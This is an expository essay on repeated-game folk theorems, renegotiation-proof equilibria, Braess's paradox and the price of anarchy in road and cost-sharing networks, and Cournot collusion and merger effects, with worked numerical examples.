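Several readers denied that the example is subgame-perfect, partly because there were two versions of it. *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”*, a follow-up post, has everyone choose 100 forever after any deviation. This is still a Nash equilibrium if $\delta$ is at least about 0.70, but it isn't subgame-perfect. Once a permanent punishment has started, nothing anyone does can end or prolong it, so each player would do better to choose 30. A commenter on that post argued that punishing those who fail to punish would not help, because a player who stays at 30 never faces more than 99.3 degrees. That is true of the permanent version, but in the one-round version players have a reason to punish, since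 the temperature returns to 99 if they all do.

Both versions have another weakness. If nobody ever deviates, a player who always chooses 99 does just as well as one who is prepared to punish, and the others cannot tell them apart. If 30 players gave up punishing, a single player could gain by staying at 30, because the later rounds would then be no hotter than 99 degrees. In the one-round version, occasional slips of the dial would give players who had stopped punishing a reason to return to the rule, because choosing 99 during a punishment would prolong it.

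### The folk theorem

The example illustrates the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. A player's minmax payoff is the most a player can secure when everyone else tries to keep it as low as possible. In the dial game it is −99.3, which a player gets by choosing 30 while the other 99 players choose 100. Payoffs are feasible if the players can produce them as an average of single-round outcomes. According to the theorem, if players are patient enough, any feasible payoffs that give every player more than their minmax payoff are the average payoffs of some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

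To see why, suppose that a plan pays a player $v$ per round. If the player departs from it, the others hold that player to the minmax payoff $w$ forever. If the most the player can get in the round of the deviation is $M$, the plan is at least as good when

$$v \ge (1-\delta)M + \delta w, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \delta \ge \frac{M - v}{M - w}.$$

Because $v$ is greater than $w$, some $\delta$ below 1 is always high enough. For permanent punishment in the dial game, the threshold for $\delta$ is $0.69/0.99$, or about 0.70.

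The Nash version does not require the punishers to be willing to punish. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin's subgame-perfect version for three or more players relies on rewarding the punishers without also rewarding the player they punish. This is impossible in the dial game, where everyone has the same payoff, so that game needed a separate check.

Every temperature from 30 to just below 99.3 can be an equilibrium, and by the same theorem cooperation can be one in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Explaining* therefore treats folk theorems as neutral, since they show that many equilibria exist but not which one will occur.

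Taylor draws a stronger moral in the post, a dialogue about whether punishment is a good idea. One character argues that new ways to punish lower players' minmax payoffs, which adds bad equilibria without adding good ones. This is right about very patient players in the prisoner's dilemma, who can already sustain cooperation, but harsher punishment can help less patient players cooperate. With the payoffs used earlier, if players could credibly hold a defector to 0 instead of 1 in later rounds, the threshold for cooperation would fall from $\delta \ge 1/2$ to $\delta \ge 1/3$.

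Many readers found it absurd that anyone would punish a person for cooling the room. That objection seems right as a prediction about people placed in cages with no history. But the rule is an equilibrium as long as no player would gain by breaking it alone once everybody expects the others to follow it, however they came to expect that. One comment quotes Scott Alexander's imaginary country in which everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and all citizens must unite to kill anyone who refuses or who fails to enforce the rules. Two rebels there would die. The dial equilibrium is much more fragile because the punishers cannot single anyone out, and two rebels cool the room by more than the punishment heats it.

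### One player who will not move

Even a single player may be enough to break the equilibrium if the others respond. *Milder temperature makes a hell stable*, a reply on the same forum, considers a player who chooses 30 in every round, whatever the others do. The rule then requires 100 in every later round, and further disobedience cannot raise that number. Each of the other players can therefore lower the temperature by 0.7 degrees without making later rounds hotter, so they all turn their dials to 30.

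This does not contradict the finding that a lone deviator loses. Nash's condition keeps the other players' strategies fixed, whereas the reply lets them adjust to a player they know to be committed. The commitment costs that player only 0.3 degrees per round if nobody responds. Suppose that a very patient player thinks that with probability $p$ everyone else will soon follow, and that otherwise nobody ever will. Staying at 30 is worthwhile if

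$$30p + 99.3(1-p) < 99,$$

which means that $p$ has to exceed only about 0.4 percent. In Aumann's stag hunt, a player had to be more than 87.5 percent sure of the other. If the most the prisoner can hope for is that one other player will join, the required probability rises to about 43 percent.

However, one player's commitment defeats this rule but not every harmful rule. The other 99 could agree to ignore the committed player, choose 99 themselves, and all choose 100 after any of them deviates. The temperature would normally be 98.31 and would rise to 99.3 during punishment. This rule is again subgame-perfect if $\delta$ is at least about 0.71. But the 99 would have to agree to ignore the committed player, whereas any player can turn a dial to 30 without an agreement.

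The forum reply also shows how to design a rule that resists $m$ committed players. The rule requires $99 - m$ in the first round. If $d$ players disobey in one round, it requires

$$\min(100,\ 99 - m + d)$$

in the next. With $m = 10$, the normal setting is 89. Ten players who stay at 30 push it to 99, which leaves room for one more degree of punishment, so the remaining 90 still have a reason to obey if they are patient enough. An eleventh pushes it to 100, and that reason disappears. It would take 16 players to gain from staying at 30 if the others kept punishing anyway.

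The design stops working at around $m = 30$. When the 70 players left to punish each raise their dials by one degree, the temperature rises by only 0.7 degrees, and one player can cancel that by turning a dial from 100 to 30. A rule that resists more committed players would need bigger steps.

A commenter on *Explaining* tested the game with a small simulation of learning agents. Each agent used one of four strategies: always 30, always 100, the harmful rule, or a random number. In each round, an agent had a one-in-eight chance of reconsidering its strategy, and was more likely to choose strategies that had earned more. In all ten runs, every agent ended up at 30 within 10,000 steps. But the agents started with random strategies, so some were probably choosing 30 from the beginning, and the runs do not show how a population that already follows the rule would escape.

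Timing can have a similar effect to commitment. *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games* studies games in which all players have the same interests but only one can move at a time. If the players are patient enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them the best possible payoff. A player who turns a dial to 30 leaves it there while the others respond, so the move works like a temporary commitment. The harmful dial equilibrium therefore depends on the players choosing simultaneously.

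A slight suspicion that the other player is committed to a fixed strategy may also be enough. In *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, Aumann and Sorin (1989) study repeated two-player games with one outcome that is best for both. If each player sees a small chance that the other is following some fixed strategy with a short memory instead of maximising payoffs, all pure-strategy equilibria come close to the best outcome. The result is for two players, so it does not cover the game with a hundred dials.

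### Players who can talk again

Prisoners who could talk would presumably agree on 30 at once. It is harder to say whether threats would still work if players could talk again after somebody broke an agreement. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubt that players will carry out a punishment that hurts them all when they can agree to skip it.

They call a subgame-perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if no future it prescribes after one history is worse for every player than the future it prescribes after another. Bernheim and Ray independently proposed an equivalent condition in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games* (1989). The 99-degree rule fails this condition because everybody would rather return to 99 immediately than spend a round at 100.

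No harmful equilibrium of the dial game passes the test. All the players have the same payoff, so if two futures have different payoffs, everyone prefers the same one. An equilibrium that passes must therefore offer the same future payoff after every history, which leaves no way to punish anyone. Each player then chooses what is best in the current round, which is 30.

Farrell and Maskin doubt that their condition is the right one for more than two players, because smaller coalitions could also renegotiate. This concern matters less here, since whatever is good for the whole group is good for every coalition within it.

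The condition removes bad equilibria only if they depend on punishments that everyone would prefer to skip. Defecting forever in the prisoner's dilemma and hunting rabbits forever in the stag hunt both meet the condition because they involve no punishment. To exclude such cases, Farrell and Maskin define a strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium, which must also never lead to a future that is worse for everyone than some other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. Some games have no such equilibrium.

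### When forgiveness undermines cooperation

Good equilibria may need punishments too. Ray (2006), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, gives this example, which two players play twice:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

(B, B) and (C, C) are equilibria of a single round, but (A, A) is not. The players can still play (A, A) in the first round, for 4 each, if they plan to follow it with (B, B) if both played A and (C, C) otherwise. A player who cheats gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in the second. But if the players can talk between rounds, both would rather play (B, B) whatever happened in the first. Cheating then goes unpunished, so they cannot sustain (A, A). Without discounting, the chance to talk lowers each player's total from 7 to 6.

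A better punishment can sometimes solve the problem. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the players can replace permanent defection with a one-round punishment. If Ann defects, she has to cooperate in the next round while Bob defects, and then both cooperate again. Bob gets 3 in the punishment round instead of 2, so he doesn't want to let her off. Ann gains 1 by cheating and loses 2 in the next round. Her gain and loss are the same if she refuses the punishment, because she then faces it in the following round. The arrangement works if $\delta \ge 1/2$, the same threshold as for permanent punishment.

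Farrell and Maskin generalize this idea. Patient players can sustain payoffs $v_1$ and $v_2$ if, for each player, there is a punishment that leaves that player with less than their $v$, even if they reply as well as they can, and gives the other player at least theirs. In *A Note on Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Guenther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2018) found an error in the proof and fixed it by making the conditions slightly stricter.

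Not every game has punishments of this kind. Farrell and Maskin discuss a version of stone, scissors, paper in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if they tie. Each player expects 1/3 in the one-round equilibrium, but taking turns to win would give them an average of 1/2. If Bob tries to punish Ann, she can play whatever beats his most likely choice. He cannot win more often than he makes that choice, so he can never earn more from the punishment than she could by resisting it. As a result, only the one-round payoffs are weakly renegotiation-proof.

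Such games are rare. Evans and Maskin (1989) prove in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* that nearly all finite two-player games have a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium that is Pareto-efficient, if the players are patient enough.

Small changes to a game can also matter. When two firms compete on price in pure strategies, the condition leaves only prices equal to the cost of making one more unit. But if prices can change only in discrete steps, the condition eliminates no relevant outcome, as Andersson and Wengström (2007) show in *A note on renegotiation in repeated Bertrand duopolies*.

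The assumption that players will always forgive is also questionable. Xue discusses an example by Geir Asheim in which two players can earn 3 each per round and either can gain 1 by cheating. The available punishment is one round in which the cheat earns 1 and the other player earns 2. With a discount factor of one half, this is just enough to deter cheating. But both players would rather skip the punishment, so the only weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium pays them 0 forever, the worst result of any subgame-perfect equilibrium.

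Xue objects that the cheat is counting on the victim to restore the agreement the cheat has just broken. The prospect of restoring it is what made cheating attractive, and a victim who saw this might well refuse. Xue therefore assumes that players who deviate cannot count on the others to renegotiate, but that the whole group can still move together to a better equilibrium. Under this assumption, the players in Asheim's example keep earning 3 each, and the prisoners choose 30.

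## Drivers on a road network: how large a group must change

In the dial game, two prisoners could break a harmful equilibrium, and all 100 benefited equally because they felt the same heat. On a congested road network, breaking a harmful equilibrium can take more than a thousand drivers, and those who stay out of the group gain more than those who join.

The best-known example is Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road makes every driver's trip longer. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess described it in 1968, in a paper that Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger (2005) translated as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*. HEGL's *Braess’s Paradox as a Routing Problem*, a page from Heidelberg University, works through a version with 4,000 drivers. They all travel from Start to End, and can go through North or South:

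| Road | Minutes with $x$ users |
|---|---|
| Start to North (narrow) | $x/100$ |
| North to End (wide) | 45 |
| Start to South (wide) | 45 |
| South to End (narrow) | $x/100$ |
| North to South (the new link) | 0 |

Before the link opens, 2,000 drivers take each of the two outer routes, and everyone needs 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. The link lets a driver use both narrow roads and avoid both wide ones. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, a narrow road takes only 40 minutes, compared with 45 for a wide road, so the route over the link is the quickest whatever the others do. Everyone takes it, and the trip lasts 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who returns to an outer route alone needs 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

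Braess says on Ruhr University Bochum's *A Paradox on Traffic Networks* that this is counterintuitive but not a real paradox, because an equilibrium and an optimum are different things.

### How many drivers have to leave the link

Suppose that $k$ drivers agree to avoid the link and split evenly between the outer routes. Each narrow road then loses $k/2$ users and takes $40 - k/200$ minutes. Members of the group use one narrow road and one wide road, while everyone else still uses both narrow roads:

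$$\text{members: } 85 - \frac{k}{200}, \qquad \text{others: } 80 - \frac{k}{100}.$$

Members travel for less than the original 80 minutes only if $k$ is greater than 1,000, which is a quarter of all the drivers. The smallest group that can gain has 1,002 members, 501 on each route, so the equilibrium is 1,001-resilient.

| Drivers who avoid the link | Minutes for members | Minutes for the others |
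|---|---|---|
| 500 | 82.5 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 70 |
| 2,000 | 75 | 60 |
| 3,500 | 67.5 | 45 |
| 4,000 | 65 | (nobody left) |

The group must also use both routes. A driver who goes through North stays on the first narrow road and leaves the second, which helps only people who use the second. Members on the northern route therefore save time only because other members take the southern route, and vice versa. If 2,000 drivers all went through North, each would still need 85 minutes.

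### Why members are tempted to go back

Drivers outside the group are free riders, because they benefit from the lighter traffic while still using the link. With 2,000 members, each outsider saves 20 minutes and each member only 5. A member who goes back to the link saves about $5 + k/200$ minutes, so the incentive to leave grows with the group. The saving is 15 minutes with 2,000 members and 25 minutes if everybody has joined.

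The 2025 paper *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* compares the paradox to the prisoner's dilemma. The comparison fits the incentives in this network, because taking the link is a dominant strategy and everyone is worse off when everyone takes it. The network therefore has no strong equilibrium. But the 80-minute equilibrium is coalition-proof by Moreno and Wooders's theorem, since some members of any group that agreed to avoid the link would want to cheat.

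An enforceable contract can remove the temptation if it takes effect only once enough drivers have signed. Suppose it needs 2,000 signatures and exactly 2,000 drivers sign. Any signer who withdrew would cancel the contract and go from 75 minutes to 80, so nobody withdraws. But the other 2,000 drivers need only 60 minutes, and everyone would rather be one of them. A contract that needs all 4,000 signatures gives every driver a 65-minute trip, but a single refusal blocks it.

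A government can act without the drivers' agreement by closing the link, which brings back the 65-minute trip, or by charging for its use. Closing it is slightly wasteful, because letting some drivers use it shortens the average trip. When all 4,000 drivers are on the outer routes, one who switches to the link saves 25 minutes and delays about 2,000 others by a hundredth of a minute each, or 20 minutes in total. The saving and the total delay become equal, at 22.5 minutes, once 500 drivers use the link. A toll that drivers consider as bad as 22.5 minutes of travel would lead to this split. The average trip would then take 64.7 minutes, not counting the toll.

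### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is the total cost at the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (2013) credits Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou with starting the study of this ratio. For the 4,000 drivers, the ratio is 80/64.7, or about 1.24.

The ratio depends heavily on how many people are driving:

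| Drivers | Minutes without the link | Minutes at equilibrium with the link | Lowest possible average | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 55 | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| 3,000 | 60 | 60 | 56.3 | 1.07 |
| 4,000 | 65 | 80 | 64.7 | 1.24 |
| 4,500 | 67.5 | 90 | 67.5 | 1.33 |
| 6,000 | 75 | 90 | 75 | 1.20 |
| 9,000 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 1 |

The link helps when there are fewer than 3,000 drivers and does harm when there are between 3,000 and 9,000. Above 4,500, the narrow roads would be slower than the wide ones if everyone used them, so some drivers return to the outer routes. At 9,000, nobody uses the link. *GNN-Guided Network Reduction for Centralized Urban Traffic Routing* (Antonov, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found the same pattern more generally, with the largest relative losses from uncoordinated driving at intermediate levels of traffic.

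The value of 1.33 at 4,500 drivers is the worst possible for roads of this kind. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 on any network where each road's travel time is a constant plus a multiple of its traffic, as long as each driver is a negligible part of the traffic.

A short proof compares the equilibrium with the best arrangement. Let road $e$ take $a_e x + b_e$ minutes with $x$ users, where neither $a_e$ nor $b_e$ is negative. Let $f_e$ be its traffic at equilibrium and $g_e$ its traffic in the best arrangement, and write $C(f)$ and $C(g)$ for the total travel times. At equilibrium, every driver is already on a quickest route. If travel times stayed fixed at their equilibrium values, moving the drivers to the best arrangement could not reduce the total, so

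$$C(f) \le \sum_e g_e\,(a_e f_e + b_e) = C(g) + \sum_e a_e\, g_e\,(f_e - g_e).$$

The product $g_e(f_e - g_e)$ is at most $f_e^2/4$, so the last sum is at most $C(f)/4$. Hence $C(f) \le C(g) + C(f)/4$, which rearranges to $C(f) \le \tfrac{4}{3}\,C(g)$.

### Sharing the cost of a link

Losses can be much larger when users help each other by sharing a fixed cost. Suppose ten firms need a data connection between the same two cities. One link costs 10 and another costs 1.10, and the firms on a link split its cost equally. If all ten share the expensive link, each pays 1. A firm that switched alone would pay 1.10, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though the firms together pay about nine times what they need to. With $n$ firms and links that cost $n$ and slightly more than 1, the price of anarchy is just under $n$.

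But any two firms can break this equilibrium by switching together. Each then pays 0.55, and would pay 1.11 if it went back alone. The eight remaining firms now pay 1.25 each, and the next one to switch would pay only 0.37. No firm can free ride on the others' switching, because each switch gives the remaining firms more reason to switch too, whereas drivers who left the link made staying on it more attractive for the rest.

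Nir Andelman, Michal Feldman and Yishay Mansour introduced the strong price of anarchy to measure the inefficiency that remains when groups can change strategies together. It uses the worst strong equilibrium where the ordinary price of anarchy uses the worst Nash equilibrium. In this example, the only strong equilibrium is for all ten firms to share the cheap link, so the strong price of anarchy is 1. In Braess's network, it is undefined because no strong equilibrium exists.

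An outcome that is stable against groups can still be inefficient. In a variant of the example, the firms can share one link that costs 1.10, or each use a private link. Firm 1's private link costs 1, firm 2's costs 1/2, and so on down to 1/10 for firm 10. If all the firms use their private links, they pay about 2.93 in total, more than two and a half times the cost of the shared link. Yet no group will switch to the shared link. If $m$ firms switched, each would pay $1.10/m$, but the highest-numbered firm among them is at least number $m$, so it already pays no more than $1/m$. The others could persuade that firm to switch with a side payment, but the definition of strong equilibrium does not include side payments.

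With $n$ players who share costs equally, a strong equilibrium can never cost more than

$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1n$$

times the minimum. To see why, imagine asking all the players to move to the cheapest arrangement together. At a strong equilibrium at least one of them would not gain, so that player already pays no more than their share in the cheapest arrangement. Set that player aside and ask the rest, and continue until nobody is left. If $m$ players use a link in the cheapest arrangement, the shares that count towards this limit are at most $1/m$ of its price, then $1/(m-1)$, and finally the whole price. For 1,000 players the sum is about 7.5, whereas Nash equilibria can cost nearly 1,000 times the minimum.

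The limits are even tighter for networks in which players build the links themselves and are worse off the farther they are from one another. The strong price of anarchy in these networks is between 3/2 and 2, according to *On Strong Equilibria and Improvement Dynamics in Network Creation Games* (2017).

### Which networks have strong equilibria

The road and cost-sharing examples are both congestion games, in which the cost of each road or link depends only on how many players use it. Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that every such game has a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. The game's potential is a sum over all roads, where each road contributes the cost per user with one user, plus the cost per user with two users, and so on up to the current number. When one player switches routes, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's cost, so nobody can gain by switching alone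 from the profile with the lowest potential.

This argument does not apply to groups. In Braess's network, the potential is 160,040 when all 4,000 drivers use the link and 220,020 when they split evenly over the outer routes. Moving to the even split saves every driver 15 minutes but raises the potential.

Ron Holzman and Nissan Law-Yone worked out which networks guarantee a strong equilibrium when costs rise with use. A network is series-parallel if it can be built from single roads by joining pieces side by side or end to end. It is extension-parallel if, in every end-to-end join, at least one of the two pieces is a single road. Holzman and Monderer (2014), in *Strong equilibrium in network congestion games*, report that a strong equilibrium always exists on extension-parallel networks, and that on any other network there are rising costs for which none exists. They also prove that every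 Nash equilibrium on an extension-parallel network is strong, even if the players have different origins and destinations.

Some road networks have no strong equilibrium. For example, Ann and Bob make a trip in two legs, and on each leg they choose between a narrow road and a wide one. The narrow road takes 10 minutes for one driver and 20 minutes each for two, and the wide one always takes 25. The narrow road is always quicker, so both take it on both legs and need 40 minutes. If Ann instead takes the wide road on the first leg and Bob takes it on the second, each needs only 35 minutes. But either could then save 5 minutes by switching back to the narrow road, so no profile here is a strong equilibrium.

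Such trades are impossible when each trip has only one leg. If a group changes roads and some road ends up busier, a member who moved there is no better off than if they had moved alone, which would not have helped them at the Nash equilibrium. If no road ends up busier, the members have only swapped places, and they cannot all have moved to a quicker road.

Braess's network without the link is extension-parallel, because each outer route joins two single roads end to end. The original 65-minute equilibrium was therefore strong, meaning that no group of drivers of any size could have improved on it. With the link, the network is not even series-parallel. *Monotonicity of Equilibria in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2023) cites a proof by Igal Milchtaich that every network that is not series-parallel contains a smaller network with Braess's shape.

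*Greediness and Equilibrium in Congestion Games* (2011) shows that if players on an extension-parallel network arrive one at a time and each takes the best route available at that moment, they end up at a Nash equilibrium. On these networks that equilibrium is also strong, so it is stable against group changes even though the players didn't plan for that.

When costs fall with use, strong equilibria are easier to guarantee. If all players have the same origin and destination, it is a strong equilibrium for them all to take the route that is cheapest when everyone shares it. With one origin and several destinations, Holzman and Monderer prove that a strong equilibrium is guaranteed to exist exactly when the network is series-parallel. But a Nash equilibrium in these games need not be strong, as the example of the ten firms on the expensive link shows.

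### Closing roads

The usual real-world example of the paradox is Stuttgart. According to *Hierarchical Traffic Networks* (2026), investment in the city centre's roads did not bring the expected improvement until the city closed a cross-street. The paper also cites a proof by Gregory Valiant and Roughgarden that the paradox is likely to occur in a natural model of random networks, not only in carefully chosen examples.

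Evidence from closures is hard to interpret, though. The transport consultancy Veitch Lister, in *Braess's paradox and generated traffic*, argues that disappearing traffic is better explained by economics than by Braess's paradox, because people drive less when driving takes more time or money. If Braess's paradox is at work, the same number of drivers arrive sooner after a closure, but if demand has fallen, fewer people make the trip. We cannot tell which happened from a report that traffic flowed better after a street closed, as in Stuttgart.

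### Coordinating drivers through navigation apps

Ordinary navigation apps look for a good route for each user separately, and this kind of choice leads to the 80-minute equilibrium. *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024) found in simulations of several cities that widespread use of such apps concentrated vehicles on fewer roads. An app with many users could instead coordinate their routes, so that they would in effect act as a group without having to negotiate.

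*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month experiment that Google ran in ten large US cities. In each city, the researchers picked about 100 congested road segments. On some days, Google Maps steered trips away from those segments onto alternatives with similar travel times, and on other days it used its normal method. The change affected fewer than 2 percent of observed trips.

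Speeds on the targeted segments rose by a median of about 2 percent. Across all affected segments, including those that received the extra traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35 percent, and by 0.5 percent at the busiest times. People who did not use the app also benefited, so they were free riders in this case too.

If 2 percent of the drivers in Braess's network avoided the link, those 80 people would need 84.6 minutes instead of 80, while everyone else would need 79.2. Google asked drivers for a much smaller sacrifice because it chose alternative routes that took about as long. A driver who switches between two equally quick routes loses nothing, but still helps others if an extra car causes less delay on the new route than on the old one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that coordination can reduce congestion, but weak evidence that drivers would accept the larger sacrifices Braess's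 network requires. The published speeds are averages for road segments, so they do not show how the rerouted drivers fared.

More ambitious schemes would assign a route to every vehicle. Antonov and colleagues point out that this requires a very large computation in a real city. They trained a neural network to identify the road segments most likely to matter, and optimized routes using only those segments. In tests on road networks from Prague, London, New York and Sydney, their method came closer than competing methods to the result of a longer computation on the full network.

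Drivers must also follow their assigned routes. One approach that Antonov and colleagues mention is to limit how much longer an assigned route may be than the driver's shortest available route. *A Cooperative Compliance Control Framework for Socially Optimal Mixed Traffic Routing* (2025) instead has the planner respond to drivers who disobey. In its simulation, the probability that a driver complied rose from 0 to about 0.9 after five decision points. Real drivers may be harder to persuade, especially if they can see how much time they would save by leaving their assigned routes.

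Even a scheme that everyone followed could attract new traffic. Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026) quotes an SFGate interview with Alexandre Bayen, a co-author of the Google study, who warned that "if you are too successful, then more people will start driving". Bayen said this was why the researchers had "only operated at the margin".

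## Firms choosing output: joint gains at the expense of others

The drivers who cause a traffic jam are also the people stuck in it. But when firms compete, their choices also affect customers, who are not players in the game, so a change that benefits every firm can still be a loss for society.

The standard example goes back to the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, who published it in 1838. Firms sell the same product, each decides how much to produce, and the price falls until buyers take the whole amount. Suppose that production costs nothing and the price is $120 - Q$, where $Q$ is total output. With two firms, the first earns

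$$q_1(120 - q_1 - q_2),$$

and does best to produce half of $120 - q_2$. The same holds for the second firm, so the only Nash equilibrium is for each to produce 40. If both cut their output to 30, each earns more, but either one can then gain by going up to 45.

| | Equilibrium | Both cut output | First firm cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 40 and 40 | 30 and 30 | 45 and 30 |
| Price | 40 | 60 | 45 |
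| First firm's profit | 1,600 | 1,800 | 2,025 |
| Second firm's profit | 1,600 | 1,800 | 1,350 |
| Buyers' surplus | 3,200 | 1,800 | 2,812.5 |
| Total | 6,400 | 5,400 | 6,187.5 |

Buyers' surplus is the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay and what they do pay, which here is $Q^2/2$. When both firms cut their output, they gain 400 between them and the buyers lose 1,400. The net loss of 1,000 is the value of the 20 units no longer produced, which would have cost nothing to make and which buyers valued at 50 each on average. The cut is a strict Pareto improvement in the game between the two firms, but not if we count the buyers.

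In principle, the buyers could pay the firms not to collude. Any payment between 400 and 1,400 would leave both sides better off than the agreement would. But thousands of buyers would have to organize, and each would prefer that the others paid.

The buyers are protected because the firms cannot trust each other. The equilibrium is not strong, since both firms gain by cutting output together, but it is coalition-proof because the game has no other Nash equilibrium. Bernheim and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria II*, apply the test of coalition-proofness to Cournot's firms and to several other economic problems.

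### Why a small joint change usually helps

The firms can gain from an agreement even if it is not the best one possible. Suppose each firm produces 40 units, and then only the first cuts its output by one unit. It earns $39 \times 41 = 1{,}599$, a loss of 1, while the second firm earns $40 \times 41 = 1{,}640$, a gain of 40. If both cut by one unit, each earns $39 \times 42 = 1{,}638$, a gain of 38.

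The loss is so small because 40 was already the first firm's best choice. Near the top of a smooth curve, the ground is almost flat. The second firm's profit is not at its highest point with respect to the first firm's output, so there the same small change has a large effect. If both firms cut by $\varepsilon$, each earns

$$(40 - \varepsilon)(40 + 2\varepsilon) = 1600 + 40\varepsilon - 2\varepsilon^2,$$

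and for small $\varepsilon$ the gain of $40\varepsilon$ far outweighs the loss of $2\varepsilon^2$.

The argument applies well beyond Cournot's model. Let each player $j$ choose a number $s_j$ and change it by a small amount $d_j$. To a first approximation, player $i$ gains

$$\sum_{j} \frac{\partial u_i}{\partial s_j}\, d_j.$$

At an equilibrium where player $i$ could move either up or down, $\partial u_i / \partial s_i$ is zero, so small changes affect player $i$'s payoff almost entirely through the other players' moves. With two players, each can move slightly in the direction that helps the other. With more players, one player's move may help some and hurt others, but there are as many strategies to adjust as payoffs to raise, so there is nearly always a combination of small changes that benefits everyone.

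Dubey (1983), in *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 1986, proves a general version. It requires three conditions:

- **Payoffs are smooth.** Each payoff function must be twice differentiable, with continuous second derivatives.
- **No player is at a corner.** If a firm can produce anything from 0 to 120, the corners are 0 and 120. If players can use mixed strategies, the corners are the pure strategies.
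- **The game is not a special case.** The result covers almost all payoff functions, and an arbitrarily small change to the payoffs is enough to remove an exception.

Under these conditions, a Nash equilibrium is not Pareto-efficient. Dubey also considers strong equilibria, defined here as those where no group can make a joint change from which some members gain and none lose, and shows that at most one player can be away from a corner. In games given by a payoff matrix, every player at such an equilibrium almost always uses a pure strategy.

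An example that Dubey credits to Rogawski illustrates the result. Ann and Bob choose a point in a square with sides of length 1. Ann chooses how far east it is and Bob how far north. Each wants the point close to a favorite spot, and their payoff is minus the squared distance to that spot. Suppose Ann's favorite is (0.2, 0.8) and Bob's is (0.8, 0.2). Each sets the coordinate they control to match their own favorite spot, so the point is (0.2, 0.2) and each gets −0.36. At the midpoint between their favorites, (0.5, 0.5), each would get −0.18.

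There are exceptions here too. If Ann and Bob agree on the east-west coordinate, the equilibrium is Bob's favorite spot, which is efficient, but the slightest disagreement usually makes it inefficient. Efficiency can be more robust at a corner of the square. If both favorites lie beyond the southwest corner, for example, both players want to be in that corner, and small changes to their favorites don't alter this.

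Matching pennies is another special case. Its mixed equilibrium is efficient because one child's gain is always the other's loss.

The equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is at a corner and is inefficient for a different reason. A player who starts to cooperate there takes a first-order loss, and mutual cooperation leaves both players better off only because each point a player gives up brings the other player two. If it brought the other player only half a point, mutual defection would be efficient.

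### When the other firms respond

With three firms, the equilibrium output is 30 each, the price is 30, and each earns 900. Suppose the first two firms agree to cut their combined output from 60 to 45, which is their best choice if the third stays at 30.

| | Pair's output | Third firm's output | Price | Profit per member of the pair | Third firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agreement | 60 | 30 | 30 | 900 | 900 |
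| The pair cuts output | 45 | 30 | 45 | 1,012.5 | 1,350 |
| The third firm responds | 45 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 843.75 | 1,406.25 |
| Both sides settle | 40 | 40 | 40 | 800 | 1,600 |

The pair gains at first, but the higher price gives the third firm a reason to produce more. Once all three firms have adjusted, each member of the pair earns less than before they cooperated, and the third firm earns twice as much as either of them.

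No other target would have raised the pair's profit. If the pair commits to a total output of $T$ and the third firm makes its best response, the price is $(120 - T)/2$ and the pair earns $T(120-T)/2$. This is highest at $T = 60$, the pair's original output.

Economists know this as the merger paradox, since a merger has the same effect as a binding agreement between the merging firms. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983), in *Losses From Horizontal Merger*, pointed out that some mergers in Cournot's model reduce the joint profits of the firms that merge. In the present example, suppose that $k$ firms merge and $m$ stay outside. The merging firms earn a total of $k\left(\frac{120}{k+m+1}\right)^2$ before the merger and $\left(\frac{120}{m+2}\right)^2$ after it. With at least two firms merging, the second amount is larger exactly when

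$$k > (m+1)^2.$$

If one firm stays outside the merger, at least five must merge to gain anything, and if two stay outside, at least ten must merge. This calculation leaves out the cost savings that real mergers often bring.

The result shows a weakness in tests that hold outsiders' strategies fixed. Under such a test, the pair's first-round profit of 1,012.5 is a reason to leave the equilibrium, but the gain lasts only until the third firm responds. It may still be worthwhile if firms commit to their output for a whole season, as farmers do when they plant. If firms can adjust every week, the pair should expect a profit of 800.

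Kóczy's *The Core in Normal Form Games* reviews other assumptions a group might make about outsiders. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern assumed that the group expects the worst. In this market, the third firm could produce 120 and drive the price to zero, so the pair's guaranteed profit is zero. But the third firm would then earn nothing either. Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens instead assumed that each outsider makes its own best response, which gives each firm in the pair a profit of 800. Kóczy also lets the outsiders form groups of their own.

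Suppose all three firms make a binding agreement to produce 20 each, but any firm may withdraw before production starts. Under the agreement, the price is 60 and each firm earns 1,200. If one firm withdrew and the other two stayed together, it would earn 1,600 and they would earn 800 each. But those two would earn 900 each if they separated, so they would separate, and the firm that left would also earn 900. A firm that foresees this stays in the agreement.

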